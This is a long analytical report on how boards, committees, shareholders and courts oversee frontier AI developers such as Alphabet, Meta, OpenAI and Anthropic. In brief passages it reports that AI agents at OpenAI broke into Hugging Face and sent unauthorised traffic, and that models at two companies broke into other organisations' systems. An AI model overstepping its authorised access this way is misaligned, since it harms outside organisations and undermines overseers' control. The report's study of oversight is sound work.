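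### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's power over their technology before they sold the company in 2014. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale, according to 9to5Google, which cited the magazine *1843*. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

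That description comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal. If it is right, few overseers at any AI company have had so much formal power. But like OpenAI's old AGI clause, the power did not cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI. And if the founders sat on the board themselves, the power protected their control at least as much as it protected the public.

DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating with Google over a separate legal structure, and their proposals included a partial spin-out, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Another idea was a legal form that nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control such powerful AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

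Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, The Verge reported. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call. He also told them that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. One member was Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, who had moved to Google the year before, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*.

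DeepMind's founders probably had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards Google owned the company and funded it. The founders and their researchers could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would have left the technology with Google. A nonprofit structure might not have fully protected them either, because Google would still have supplied the money and probably the computers, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

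### Who decides on Gemini releases

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's own policy on models with dangerous capabilities, so the people who approve a Gemini model under it work for Alphabet, and their superiors can overrule them. Alphabet told its shareholders that operating teams are the first to look for AI risks, senior managers oversee this work, and the full board oversees AI strategy and risk.

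In October 2025 Alphabet's board added a Risk and Compliance Committee of three independent directors. It covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed". Its members can inspect all of Alphabet's records, question any employee and hire advisers without managers' consent. The committee has better rights to information than many safety committees, but none of the duties Alphabet lists lets it approve or stop a model. If its members thought a Gemini release too dangerous, they would have to persuade the full board to intervene.

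The committee met once in 2025. Its three members also make up the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times that year. Roger Ferguson and Marty Chávez work for investment firms, and Robin Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. They are well qualified to ask about legal exposure but would need help to judge whether a model's safety tests were adequate.

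According to a former employee's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, DeepMind's managers do not always decide how Google uses their models. Before Google signed an AI contract with the Pentagon, the employee sent Hassabis a proposal. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and nothing came of it. The employee writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, but that it did, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is one side's account, and it concerns a contract rather than the release of a model. It is consistent with the outcome in 2021, when Google kept the final say over DeepMind's technology.

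### Meta's delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". He cited the delay as evidence that each laboratory can set a safe pace by itself, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." The text of his post appears in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026).

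Accounts differ on what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. If Meta delayed only the agent, it could have kept using the underlying model internally or in other products.

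The delay is some evidence that a controlling founder can be patient. Meta's competitors released new models during those months, and nobody is publicly known to have forced Zuckerberg to wait.

But Zuckerberg disclosed the delay afterwards, when it helped him argue against an industry-wide slowdown. His post did not give the original launch date, describe the problem Meta had found, or name anyone who had asked for more time. Software is often late for ordinary reasons, and a company would rather attribute a delay to safety than to a product that did not work well enough. Test results from before the delay and a launch plan that Meta then changed would make his explanation much more convincing.

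Even if safety was the only reason, the delay does not show that anyone can overrule Zuckerberg. He called it part of Meta's "day-to-day work" and mentioned no board committee. Meta has its own framework for frontier models, but whoever approves a release under it works for a company he runs. He also wrote that Meta consults independent evaluators and advisers in several areas, but he did not say that they could stop a launch.

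Zuckerberg mainly argues that laboratories have strong incentives to be careful, because customers will avoid agents that disobey them and courts can hold companies liable for harm. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, but less convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than everything the company owns.

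### How shareholders voted on AI oversight

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, investors including the United Church of Canada's pension plan proposed making the Audit Committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to human rights. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. The board replied that all directors already oversaw AI, and that broadly worded duties let the committees adapt as risks changed.

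*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) credits this proposal with leading Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee, because the company did so before the vote. That seems wrong. In their statement, the investors criticise changes made in the same month that Alphabet created the committee, so they must have written it afterwards.

Neither company publishes results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how the other shareholders voted. If the founders cast all their votes against a proposal, as their boards recommended, the estimate is:

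Support among others = votes for ÷ (votes for + votes against − founders' votes)

Page and Brin have about 7,480 million votes. The proposal on AI oversight received 461 million votes for and 11,863 million against, so its estimated support among other shareholders was:

461 ÷ (461 + 11,863 − 7,480) = 461 ÷ 4,844 ≈ 10 percent

The table applies the same method to other proposals, with votes in millions and abstentions left out.

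| Proposal in 2026 | For | Against | Support, all votes | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the Audit Committee | 461 | 11,863 | 4% | 10% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9% | 24% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12% | 31% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31% | 79% |
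| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 504 | 4,447 | 10% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 7% | 21% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 1,313 | 3,648 | 26% | 85% |

If the founders did not cast all their votes against a proposal, other shareholders opposed it more than the table suggests. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gets higher figures, 11.5 percent for AI oversight and 96 percent for equal votes, because it excludes all ten-vote shares, including those held by Doerr and others.

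Without the founders' extra votes, all five AI proposals would still have failed, but the proposals for equal voting rights would have passed easily at both companies. At Meta, about 65 percent of the other votes also supported publishing voting results by share class. Outside shareholders evidently object much more to the founders' control than to how the boards oversee AI.

These votes are only indirect evidence of whether investors would support a safety committee that could stop a release. None of the AI proposals would have given anyone that power, and some shareholders may have considered Alphabet's new committee sufficient. But investors who mostly rejected a change to a committee's written duties seem unlikely to demand that a committee be able to block a profitable model.

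### The five questions at both companies

| Question | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | Shareholders elect directors every year; Page and Brin decide if they agree | Shareholders elect directors every year; Zuckerberg decides |
| What do they see? | Managers' reports; the Risk and Compliance Committee also has access to all records and employees | Unclear; Zuckerberg both runs the company and chairs the board |
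| What can they stop? | The full board can overrule managers; the committee has no stated power over releases | The full board can overrule managers; no committee is known to have a veto |
| Who can overrule them? | Page and Brin together, by replacing directors | Zuckerberg alone, by replacing directors |
| Did they ever change a release decision? | No publicly known case | No publicly known case; Zuckerberg presented the Muse delay as the company's own decision |

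At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin could restrain Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, if they thought he was moving too fast, and a director worried about a model could appeal to them. A Meta director with the same worry would have to appeal to Mark Zuckerberg, who is both the controlling shareholder and the chief executive.

### What a veto would change

Suppose Alphabet gave its Risk and Compliance Committee the right to hold back a Gemini model. The committee's three members are worried about a release that Page, Brin and Pichai want to go ahead. The other four directors split evenly, leaving the board divided five to five. Without a veto, the release would go ahead, because the worried directors lack the six votes they need to stop it. The committee could use its veto to hold the model back, because the founders' side also lacks the six votes it needs to change the committee's powers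 or members.

Managers would also have to bring the committee their test results before launch, and they might add safeguards in advance to avoid a refusal.

The founders could still win by changing the board. Alphabet's shareholders can remove directors with or without cause, and Page and Brin together have more than half of the votes. If one of them sided with the committee, the other would need support from outside shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg alone could remove a director whom every other shareholder wanted to keep, or keep one whom most of them opposed. John Elkann was re-elected at Meta's 2026 meeting although shareholders withheld 859 million votes from him. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes for Elkann, about 55 percent of the other votes were withheld.

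A founder might have to wait until the next annual meeting to replace the committee's members, and by then a delay of several months could have served its purpose. Dismissing directors because they considered a model dangerous would also attract regulators' attention and might drive researchers to competitors. A founder would probably not take those risks to avoid a delay of a few weeks, but might if the model were worth many billions. Directors who expected to be dismissed could approve the release to keep their seats.

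A committee would be more independent of the founders if someone else appointed its members, as a trust does for most of Anthropic's directors. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders would have to agree to this because they control the votes. A government with legal grounds to act can impose a committee without the founders' support, as the FTC did when its settlement with Meta required an independent privacy committee.

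## Lawsuit settlements when a controller or investor has a stake in the outcome

Meta agreed to create its privacy committee to settle an FTC case in which Mark Zuckerberg could have become a defendant, so he had a personal interest in the terms even though the company would pay. A controlling shareholder in this position may want the company to overpay to keep him out of court. He may also have the company drop its claims against another firm in return for a favour to a second business he owns. But a settlement can also limit a controller or large investor if it gives independent directors powers that he cannot easily take back.

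### Who approves a settlement

Managers usually settle a company's ordinary lawsuits, and the board approves the large settlements. Judges rarely consider whether the amount was good for shareholders. In a derivative suit, however, shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. Any money goes to the company, and a judge must approve the settlement (Claims Journal, 2025).

A board can also hand a derivative suit to a special litigation committee, a group of directors who investigate the claims and decide whether the company should pursue them. The accused directors often help to choose its members. In *Zapata v. Maldonado*, a Delaware case from 1981, the board replaced a few directors and put the new ones on a committee, which then asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Open Casebook's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (2025). Delaware's supreme court responded with a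 test in two steps:

1. The committee must show that its members were independent, that they investigated in good faith and that they had reasonable grounds for their conclusions.
2. If it succeeds, the judge applies his or her own business judgment to decide whether the suit should end.

The first step can be demanding. *Chancery Denies SLC's Motion to Terminate Coinbase Derivative Suit* (Cabin, Feldman and Herrold, 2026) describes a suit against directors and officers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who had sold about $2.9 billion of shares shortly before bad news. A committee of two directors reviewed roughly 60,000 documents, interviewed 21 witnesses and cleared the defendants in a 332-page report. In January 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick rejected the committee's request to end the case because one member, Gokul Rajaram, was too close to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen,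 a defendant. Andreessen had invested in Rajaram's start-up, and their firms had invested in the same companies at least 50 times in six years. Rajaram swore that he would sue the defendants without hesitation if necessary, but McCormick considered this irrelevant.

Many directors of AI developers belong to the same small group of technology investors. Steve Jurvetson, for example, counts as independent at SpaceX under Nasdaq's rules, but he would probably struggle to pass this test in a suit against Musk because he spent eleven years on Tesla's board.

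Other committees have succeeded. At the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco, most defendants settled while the committee's request was pending, and the court then ended the claims against the remaining one, a private investment firm, according to Justia. Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees* reports that a judge accepted that a committee's only member was independent even though the member had exchanged messages with someone he was investigating.

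The *Zapata* test applies only when a committee tries to end a derivative suit, so a company that settles with a regulator or a competitor does not have to pass it, even if the settlement benefits its controller.

### Delaware's 2025 statute

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) made it easier for companies to protect deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. It shields most such deals from damages and court orders for breach of duty if a committee of at least two directors approves them. The committee must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and its members must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by a majority of the votes cast by unconnected shareholders also suffices.

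The statute's wording seems broad enough to cover some lawsuit settlements, although it does not mention them. It applies to any transaction that gives a controller a benefit other shareholders do not get. For directors, a benefit includes avoiding harm. A payment that lets a controller avoid going to court could therefore qualify, and a committee's approval could protect it from challenge.

Two other provisions weaken shareholders' position. The law now strongly presumes that a director has no disqualifying interest if the director meets the stock exchange's test of independence from the company and its controller. Showing that the controller nominated or elected the director is not enough to rebut this presumption. The law also limits which records shareholders can inspect before they sue. They can generally see minutes, board papers and similar formal documents, but a court can order a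 company to produce directors' private emails only in narrow circumstances.

Delaware's supreme court upheld the statute's protections in February 2026 (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026). In June, a lower court applied the presumption of independence for the first time, in a case about pay, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026).

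The first ruling on whether a deal qualified for protection came in August and concerned the food company Whole Earth Brands. According to the complaint, its chief executive leaked confidential information to his father's firm, which then offered to buy the company. He resigned as chief executive after the board discovered the leak, but he stayed on as a director and kept receiving and leaking confidential papers. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found it conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, so she refused to protect the deal at that early stage. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) notes that she still dismissed the claims against most of the directors because the company's charter shielded them from damages for carelessness.

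Will also treated as independent a director who had earned more than $12 million over about ten years from someone with an interest in the deal. This is hard to reconcile with McCormick's treatment of Rajaram without considering the burden of proof. The Coinbase committee had to prove its independence, whereas the Whole Earth shareholders had to overcome the new presumption. The Whole Earth rule is much better for a controller with friendly directors.

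### Whether Facebook overpaid to protect Zuckerberg

In July 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could see their data. The FTC began investigating after reports that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

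Shareholders claimed that Facebook had paid far too much to protect Zuckerberg. According to Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Sued By Pension Funds Over Alleged Governance Issues*, they alleged that the FTC had planned to sue Zuckerberg personally, that Facebook agreed to pay only if the FTC dropped that plan, and that the fine would otherwise have been closer to $106 million. If so, Facebook paid about 47 times what it had to.

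Facebook's own files gave the shareholders some support. In 2021 Delaware judge Joseph Slights cited a paper that the law firm Gibson Dunn had written for the board. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Questions Why Facebook May Have Overpaid in Data Privacy Settlement* (2021), he found nothing in the documents to explain why Facebook would "pay more than its (apparently) maximum exposure to settle a claim". Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Partially Grants Section 220 Demand* explains that he ordered the company to hand over directors' electronic messages about the settlement but let it withhold legally privileged documents. Such messages would be harder for shareholders to get under the 2025 statute.

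Jeffrey Zients, a director from 2018 to 2020, defended the settlement at trial. He testified that the FTC had first wanted "tens of billions of dollars" and that the company thought it important to reach a deal that did not name Zuckerberg as a defendant, according to BusinessWorld's *Trial begins as Meta investors try to recoup $8 billion*. He saw no sign that Zuckerberg had done anything wrong and thought Facebook needed him as chief executive. Press accounts of his testimony do not show which other directors negotiated.

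His testimony supports both sides. It confirms that the company aimed partly to protect Zuckerberg, but shareholders might also have lost money if a personal case had distracted or removed him. If the FTC did first demand tens of billions of dollars, $5 billion may have been a good price. Settling the question would require knowing what the FTC would have accepted if Facebook had let it sue Zuckerberg.

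Even directors with no ties to Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to accept the settlement. According to a Los Angeles Times (2019) column, it released the entire board, along with Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, from liability for the company's past violations. A committee of directors who had joined after the violations would have been better placed to judge the price.

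### The privacy committee as a model

The same settlement gave Facebook's board stronger tools for oversight than most AI safety committees have. The order lasts 20 years, and the FTC described its main terms:

- An independent nominating committee chooses the members of the privacy committee, and the board can dismiss them only by a supermajority.
- The privacy committee approves the officers who run the privacy programme, and only it can remove them. Zuckerberg cannot.
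- An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter and may not rely mainly on managers' assurances. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- The company must review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.
- Zuckerberg must certify compliance to the FTC every quarter and every year, and faces civil and criminal penalties if he does so falsely.

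A safety committee with these rights would hear about dangerous models from people the chief executive could not fire. At OpenAI, by contrast, company leaders appoint the advisory group that judges whether safeguards are good enough.

However, the FTC's announcement mentions no power for the committee to veto a product. It also describes no limit on Zuckerberg's votes as a shareholder, so he may still be able to replace the committee's members at an annual meeting. The *Los Angeles Times* column called the required changes "plainly ineffective and easy for the company to subvert", but it was published on the day of the announcement, before anyone could have seen how the committee worked. The requirement to review products before launch probably changed how Facebook prepared them, but there is no publicly known case of the committee stopping one.

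### How the shareholders' suit ended

The shareholders' case began in 2018 and took seven years to reach trial. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue before they can do so themselves, unless the board could not consider the request impartially. In 2023 Judge Travis Laster let the case go ahead because he found reasonable doubt that most of the relevant directors would confront Zuckerberg. SecurityWeek reports that many of these directors had close personal and business ties to him. Laster had to assume the complaint was true, so he did not find that the directors had given in to Zuckerberg.

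The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony. Their lawyers had questioned Zuckerberg beforehand, but he never had to testify in open court. The agreement included these terms:

- Insurers paid $190 million to Meta. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of it, or $57 million, according to PPC Land.
- Meta promised stricter privacy monitoring, better protection for employees who report privacy failures, and a code of conduct to help directors avoid conflicts of interest, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

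The Delaware court approved the settlement in April 2026. The shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so they recovered less than 3 percent of it. Insurers paid, so the settlement apparently cost Zuckerberg and the directors nothing. A small payment can mean that the claims were weak or that the shareholders' lawyers did not want to risk losing after seven years.

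Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) explains that the Meta case was the first trial of a *Caremark* claim, which accuses directors of failing to oversee a company's risks. The settlement also prevented a judgment that could have clarified how much directors must do after repeated warnings. Directors of an AI developer face much the same question when staff report dangerous behaviour in a model.

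An earlier shareholder suit did more to limit Zuckerberg. Facebook dropped a plan in 2017, shortly before trial, to issue non-voting shares that would have let him sell or give away much of his stake and still control the company. The company again bore the cost. It spent more than $20 million on its defence and then paid over $68 million in fees to the shareholders' lawyers, according to Justia's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*.

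### Musk against OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft ended in a verdict. He sought $150 billion, arguing that OpenAI had put commercial interests first, especially through its partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI replied that it could not have raised enough money as an ordinary nonprofit and that Musk had once supported commercial structures himself. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk said he would appeal. In November Infobae reported no further step.

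The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's directors had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, whether Microsoft shared responsibility if they had, or how much influence a charity's directors may give investors in return for money. If Musk wins an appeal on the time limit, another court may have to decide these questions.

A settlement would have put OpenAI's directors in a difficult position. Microsoft was both a co-defendant and OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, so it had its own reasons to want the case to end. Musk owned a competing AI developer, so if he had demanded stricter limits on investors or slower releases, the directors would have had to judge whether he was offering a safeguard or trying to weaken a competitor. They would also have had to notify California if the terms changed the Foundation's control of the company.

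The trial was more useful to outsiders than the verdict because it made public Kolter's testimony about the two delays and much of the evidence about Altman's dismissal. If the parties had settled before the trial, this evidence might have stayed private, much as Zuckerberg's settlement spared him from testifying.

### The confidential deal with Apple

Musk's companies X and xAI settled with Apple on undisclosed terms. They had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the two had shut out competing chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone, and that Apple had pushed X and rival chatbots down its app store rankings. Apple called the accusations speculation.

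On 14 September 2026 Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple. Their filing gave no reason and did not mention a settlement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), but a settlement later came to light. A federal court in Texas refused OpenAI's request to see the terms because they were not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

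The claims against OpenAI continue. Infobae reports that Judge Mark Pittman has scheduled a jury trial for 15 March 2027 and expects it to last at most three or four days. OpenAI has asked him to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that its arrangement with Apple is not exclusive.

Independent directors have no documented role in the Apple settlement. SpaceX already owned X and xAI at the time of the settlement, so its shareholders had an interest in what Apple gave in return. Any payment from Apple to SpaceX would have benefited all shareholders, including Musk, in proportion to their stakes. Musk would have had a conflict of interest if Apple had instead done a favour for Tesla or for him personally, but there is no evidence that it did. SpaceX's audit committee would not normally review a settlement with an outside company such as Apple, and few shareholders own enough of SpaceX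 to sue over a hidden favour.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Anthropic's copyright settlement is a useful comparison because no investor or founder had an obvious separate interest in it. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic was the only defendant. Its shareholders bore the cost through their stakes, and neither Amazon nor Google is known to have received anything in return.

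Judge William Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval that month. His job was to protect the authors, so his approval does not show how Anthropic's directors reached their decision. There is no public account of a special committee or any role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or delay a model.

### What a settlement could change about AI releases

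None of these settlements is known to have delayed an AI model or given a safety committee more power. Facebook's agreement with the FTC came closest because it required a review before each launch, but that review covered privacy. The attorneys general protected a safety committee's powers at OpenAI through their review of its restructuring, not a lawsuit settlement. In both cases, the government had something the company wanted. Shareholders who sue mainly want money, and a competitor such as Musk may want better terms for his own products.

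California's suit over the Hugging Face breach could lead to such an agreement. If OpenAI settles, Attorney General Rob Bonta could ask for an outside assessor who reports directly to the safety committee, or for safety staff whom only the committee can dismiss. OpenAI's directors might also be tempted to offer a larger payment in return for terms that protect Altman or themselves. Directors who did not oversee the company before July could best judge such an offer, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September, is one of the few.

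## What studies measure at AI companies and in other industries

California will have little systematic evidence about which kinds of board oversight work if it negotiates new terms with OpenAI. Researchers have graded AI companies' written commitments, but no known study counts the releases that a board committee delayed or changed. Records from corporate buyouts and aviation go back further, though the law in those fields protects different people.

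### What twelve companies promise on paper

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published policies for managing catastrophic risks, called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. The researchers then calculated weighted averages of the scores.

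Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall. On governance, it would have scored 75 percent, compared with a median of 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted governance methods that banks and airlines already use, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

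The table gives their governance scores for five developers, in percent.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49 | 35 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Board risk committee | 25 | 90 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Senior risk officer | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group that can challenge managers | 25 | 50 | 10 or less | 25 | 10 or less |
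| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| External audit | 75 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers found board-level risk oversight at only three companies: OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver, which scored 90 percent each, and Anthropic, which scored 25 percent. Counting Anthropic is generous, because it had no board risk committee at the time. It got partial credit because its board approved changes to its policy and received reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

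Stelling and colleagues conclude that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, "without sufficient board-level challenge or oversight". Most companies did much better at explaining how they make these decisions, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. But a clear procedure can still leave the decision with managers, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic.

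All these scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, so they may miss a strict committee that a company's framework does not mention, or a detailed promise that the company breaks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its results. The researchers also did not judge the quality of promised processes, so a company could score well for promising an external audit even if it chose an incompetent auditor.

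OpenAI's 90 percent is less informative than it seems. It is based on the Safety and Security Committee's right to review decisions under the Preparedness Framework. It does not account for how many directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards. It also omits the committee's stronger right to halt releases, because that right appears in the agreement with California and not in the framework.

Anthropic's scores are out of date because they apply to its May 2025 policy. Since then, the company has set up a safety and risk committee and dropped its pledge to pause. A new assessment could well raise its score for board oversight and lower its score for stopping development when safeguards fail.

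The researchers also compared older and newer versions of two frameworks. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review decisions, but the next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind may still use the same councils, but outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible.

Other indexes cover more than frameworks and rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, ranks DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, also does, with 20 percent for DeepMind and 5 for Meta. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

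OpenAI and Anthropic, both at the top of the ranking, disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. One might expect fewer serious incidents at these companies if high scores reflected safer conduct. The disclosures don't make the scores worthless, since the two companies build some of the most capable models and may look harder for such incidents. But they are a reason not to treat a good framework as evidence that a board can restrain its managers.

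### A proposal for public decision records

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish the information that a graded framework leaves out. Their October 2026 paper *Who Can Say No?* puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
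3. What happens once AI systems build new ones too quickly for people to check?

An adequate answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company must also show that someone has used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody has.

OpenAI could already meet part of this standard, because Zico Kolter has testified about the two delays his committee requested. But the public doesn't know who made the final decision in either case.

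The paper proposes a decision record to make such information routinely available. Before releasing a model or starting an important training run, a company would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. It would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary with the name of the person who decided. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior employees could speak up safely.

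Such a register could show whether managers changed a model before a committee approved it, which a list of approvals alone does not show. Managers could still keep early drafts out of the register, so the paper also proposes recording earlier choices, such as which incidents a company classed as minor.

Naming one person fits awkwardly with boards, whose directors decide by vote. It could also make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this danger to a surgeon keeping his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. They propose judging whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, not whether the outcome was good. That would reduce the problem, but a director facing public anger after a disaster may not trust reviewers to keep to that standard.

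The paper goes beyond board committees and proposes a supervisor inside each company who could halt large training runs, releases of very capable models and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. Participating companies would pay into a common fund, so none could punish a supervisor by withholding money. Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board committee that meets every few months could easily miss such a warning too.

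Most of this is argument rather than measurement. The researchers collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and matched them to their questions themselves. They did not compare organisations that had such mechanisms with similar ones that lacked them. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. One of their examples shows how a formal power can fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

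Rosenbacke and colleagues also want investors to ask the three questions and vote based on the answers. This would turn investors' influence towards safety, but outside shareholders at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic would lose such votes if the founders voted together against them. Those shareholders could still sell their shares or refuse to provide new money.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

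*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) closely paraphrases the clause on boards: an independent committee should oversee the teams running the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure the company fixes the problems they identify.

A committee that hears directly from auditors depends less on the chief executive's summary. Under the accord, the committee would make sure that problems get fixed, but press accounts mention no power to delay a release until they are. OpenAI's committee already has that power. SpaceX has no publicly known AI safety committee, so the accord would require a bigger change there.

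The accord is voluntary, and its signatories include the people such committees would have to restrain. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg signed for companies whose directors they can replace. If they create these committees, they will also choose the members unless they give up that power. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

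Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies, both important investors in frontier AI companies, can still sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without having promised a board committee of their own.

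The accord may be valuable mainly because outsiders can partly check it. They can look for the name, members and charter of each company's committee, but it is much harder to find out whether the committee receives the auditors' unedited reports.

### Prices in buyouts by controlling shareholders

Researchers can measure the effects of special committees more easily because each deal has a price. When a controlling shareholder buys out the other shareholders, researchers can compare how much those shareholders gain under different procedures.

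In a 2007 study, Harvard professor Guhan Subramanian compared two ways for a controlling shareholder to buy out the other shareholders of a Delaware company, which a 2001 court ruling had placed under different legal standards. In a merger, a special committee normally negotiated the deal and could refuse it, and judges could examine whether it was fair. In a tender offer, the controlling shareholder made an offer directly to the other shareholders, and judges intervened much less. Subramanian found that the other shareholders gained less in tender offers than in mergers.

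This suggests that a committee gets better terms if it can refuse a deal and has a court's backing. However, controlling shareholders chose the procedure themselves, and those who planned to pay little may have preferred tender offers. In that case, the procedure did not cause the whole difference.

Later work by Fernán Restrepo, some of it with Subramanian, found that when courts changed the rules, lawyers adopted the procedures that judges rewarded, including approval by both a committee and a vote of outside shareholders. The evidence that this combination raises prices is much weaker. A controlling shareholder who expects to need both approvals may offer more from the start, or may start low so that the committee can appear to win an increase.

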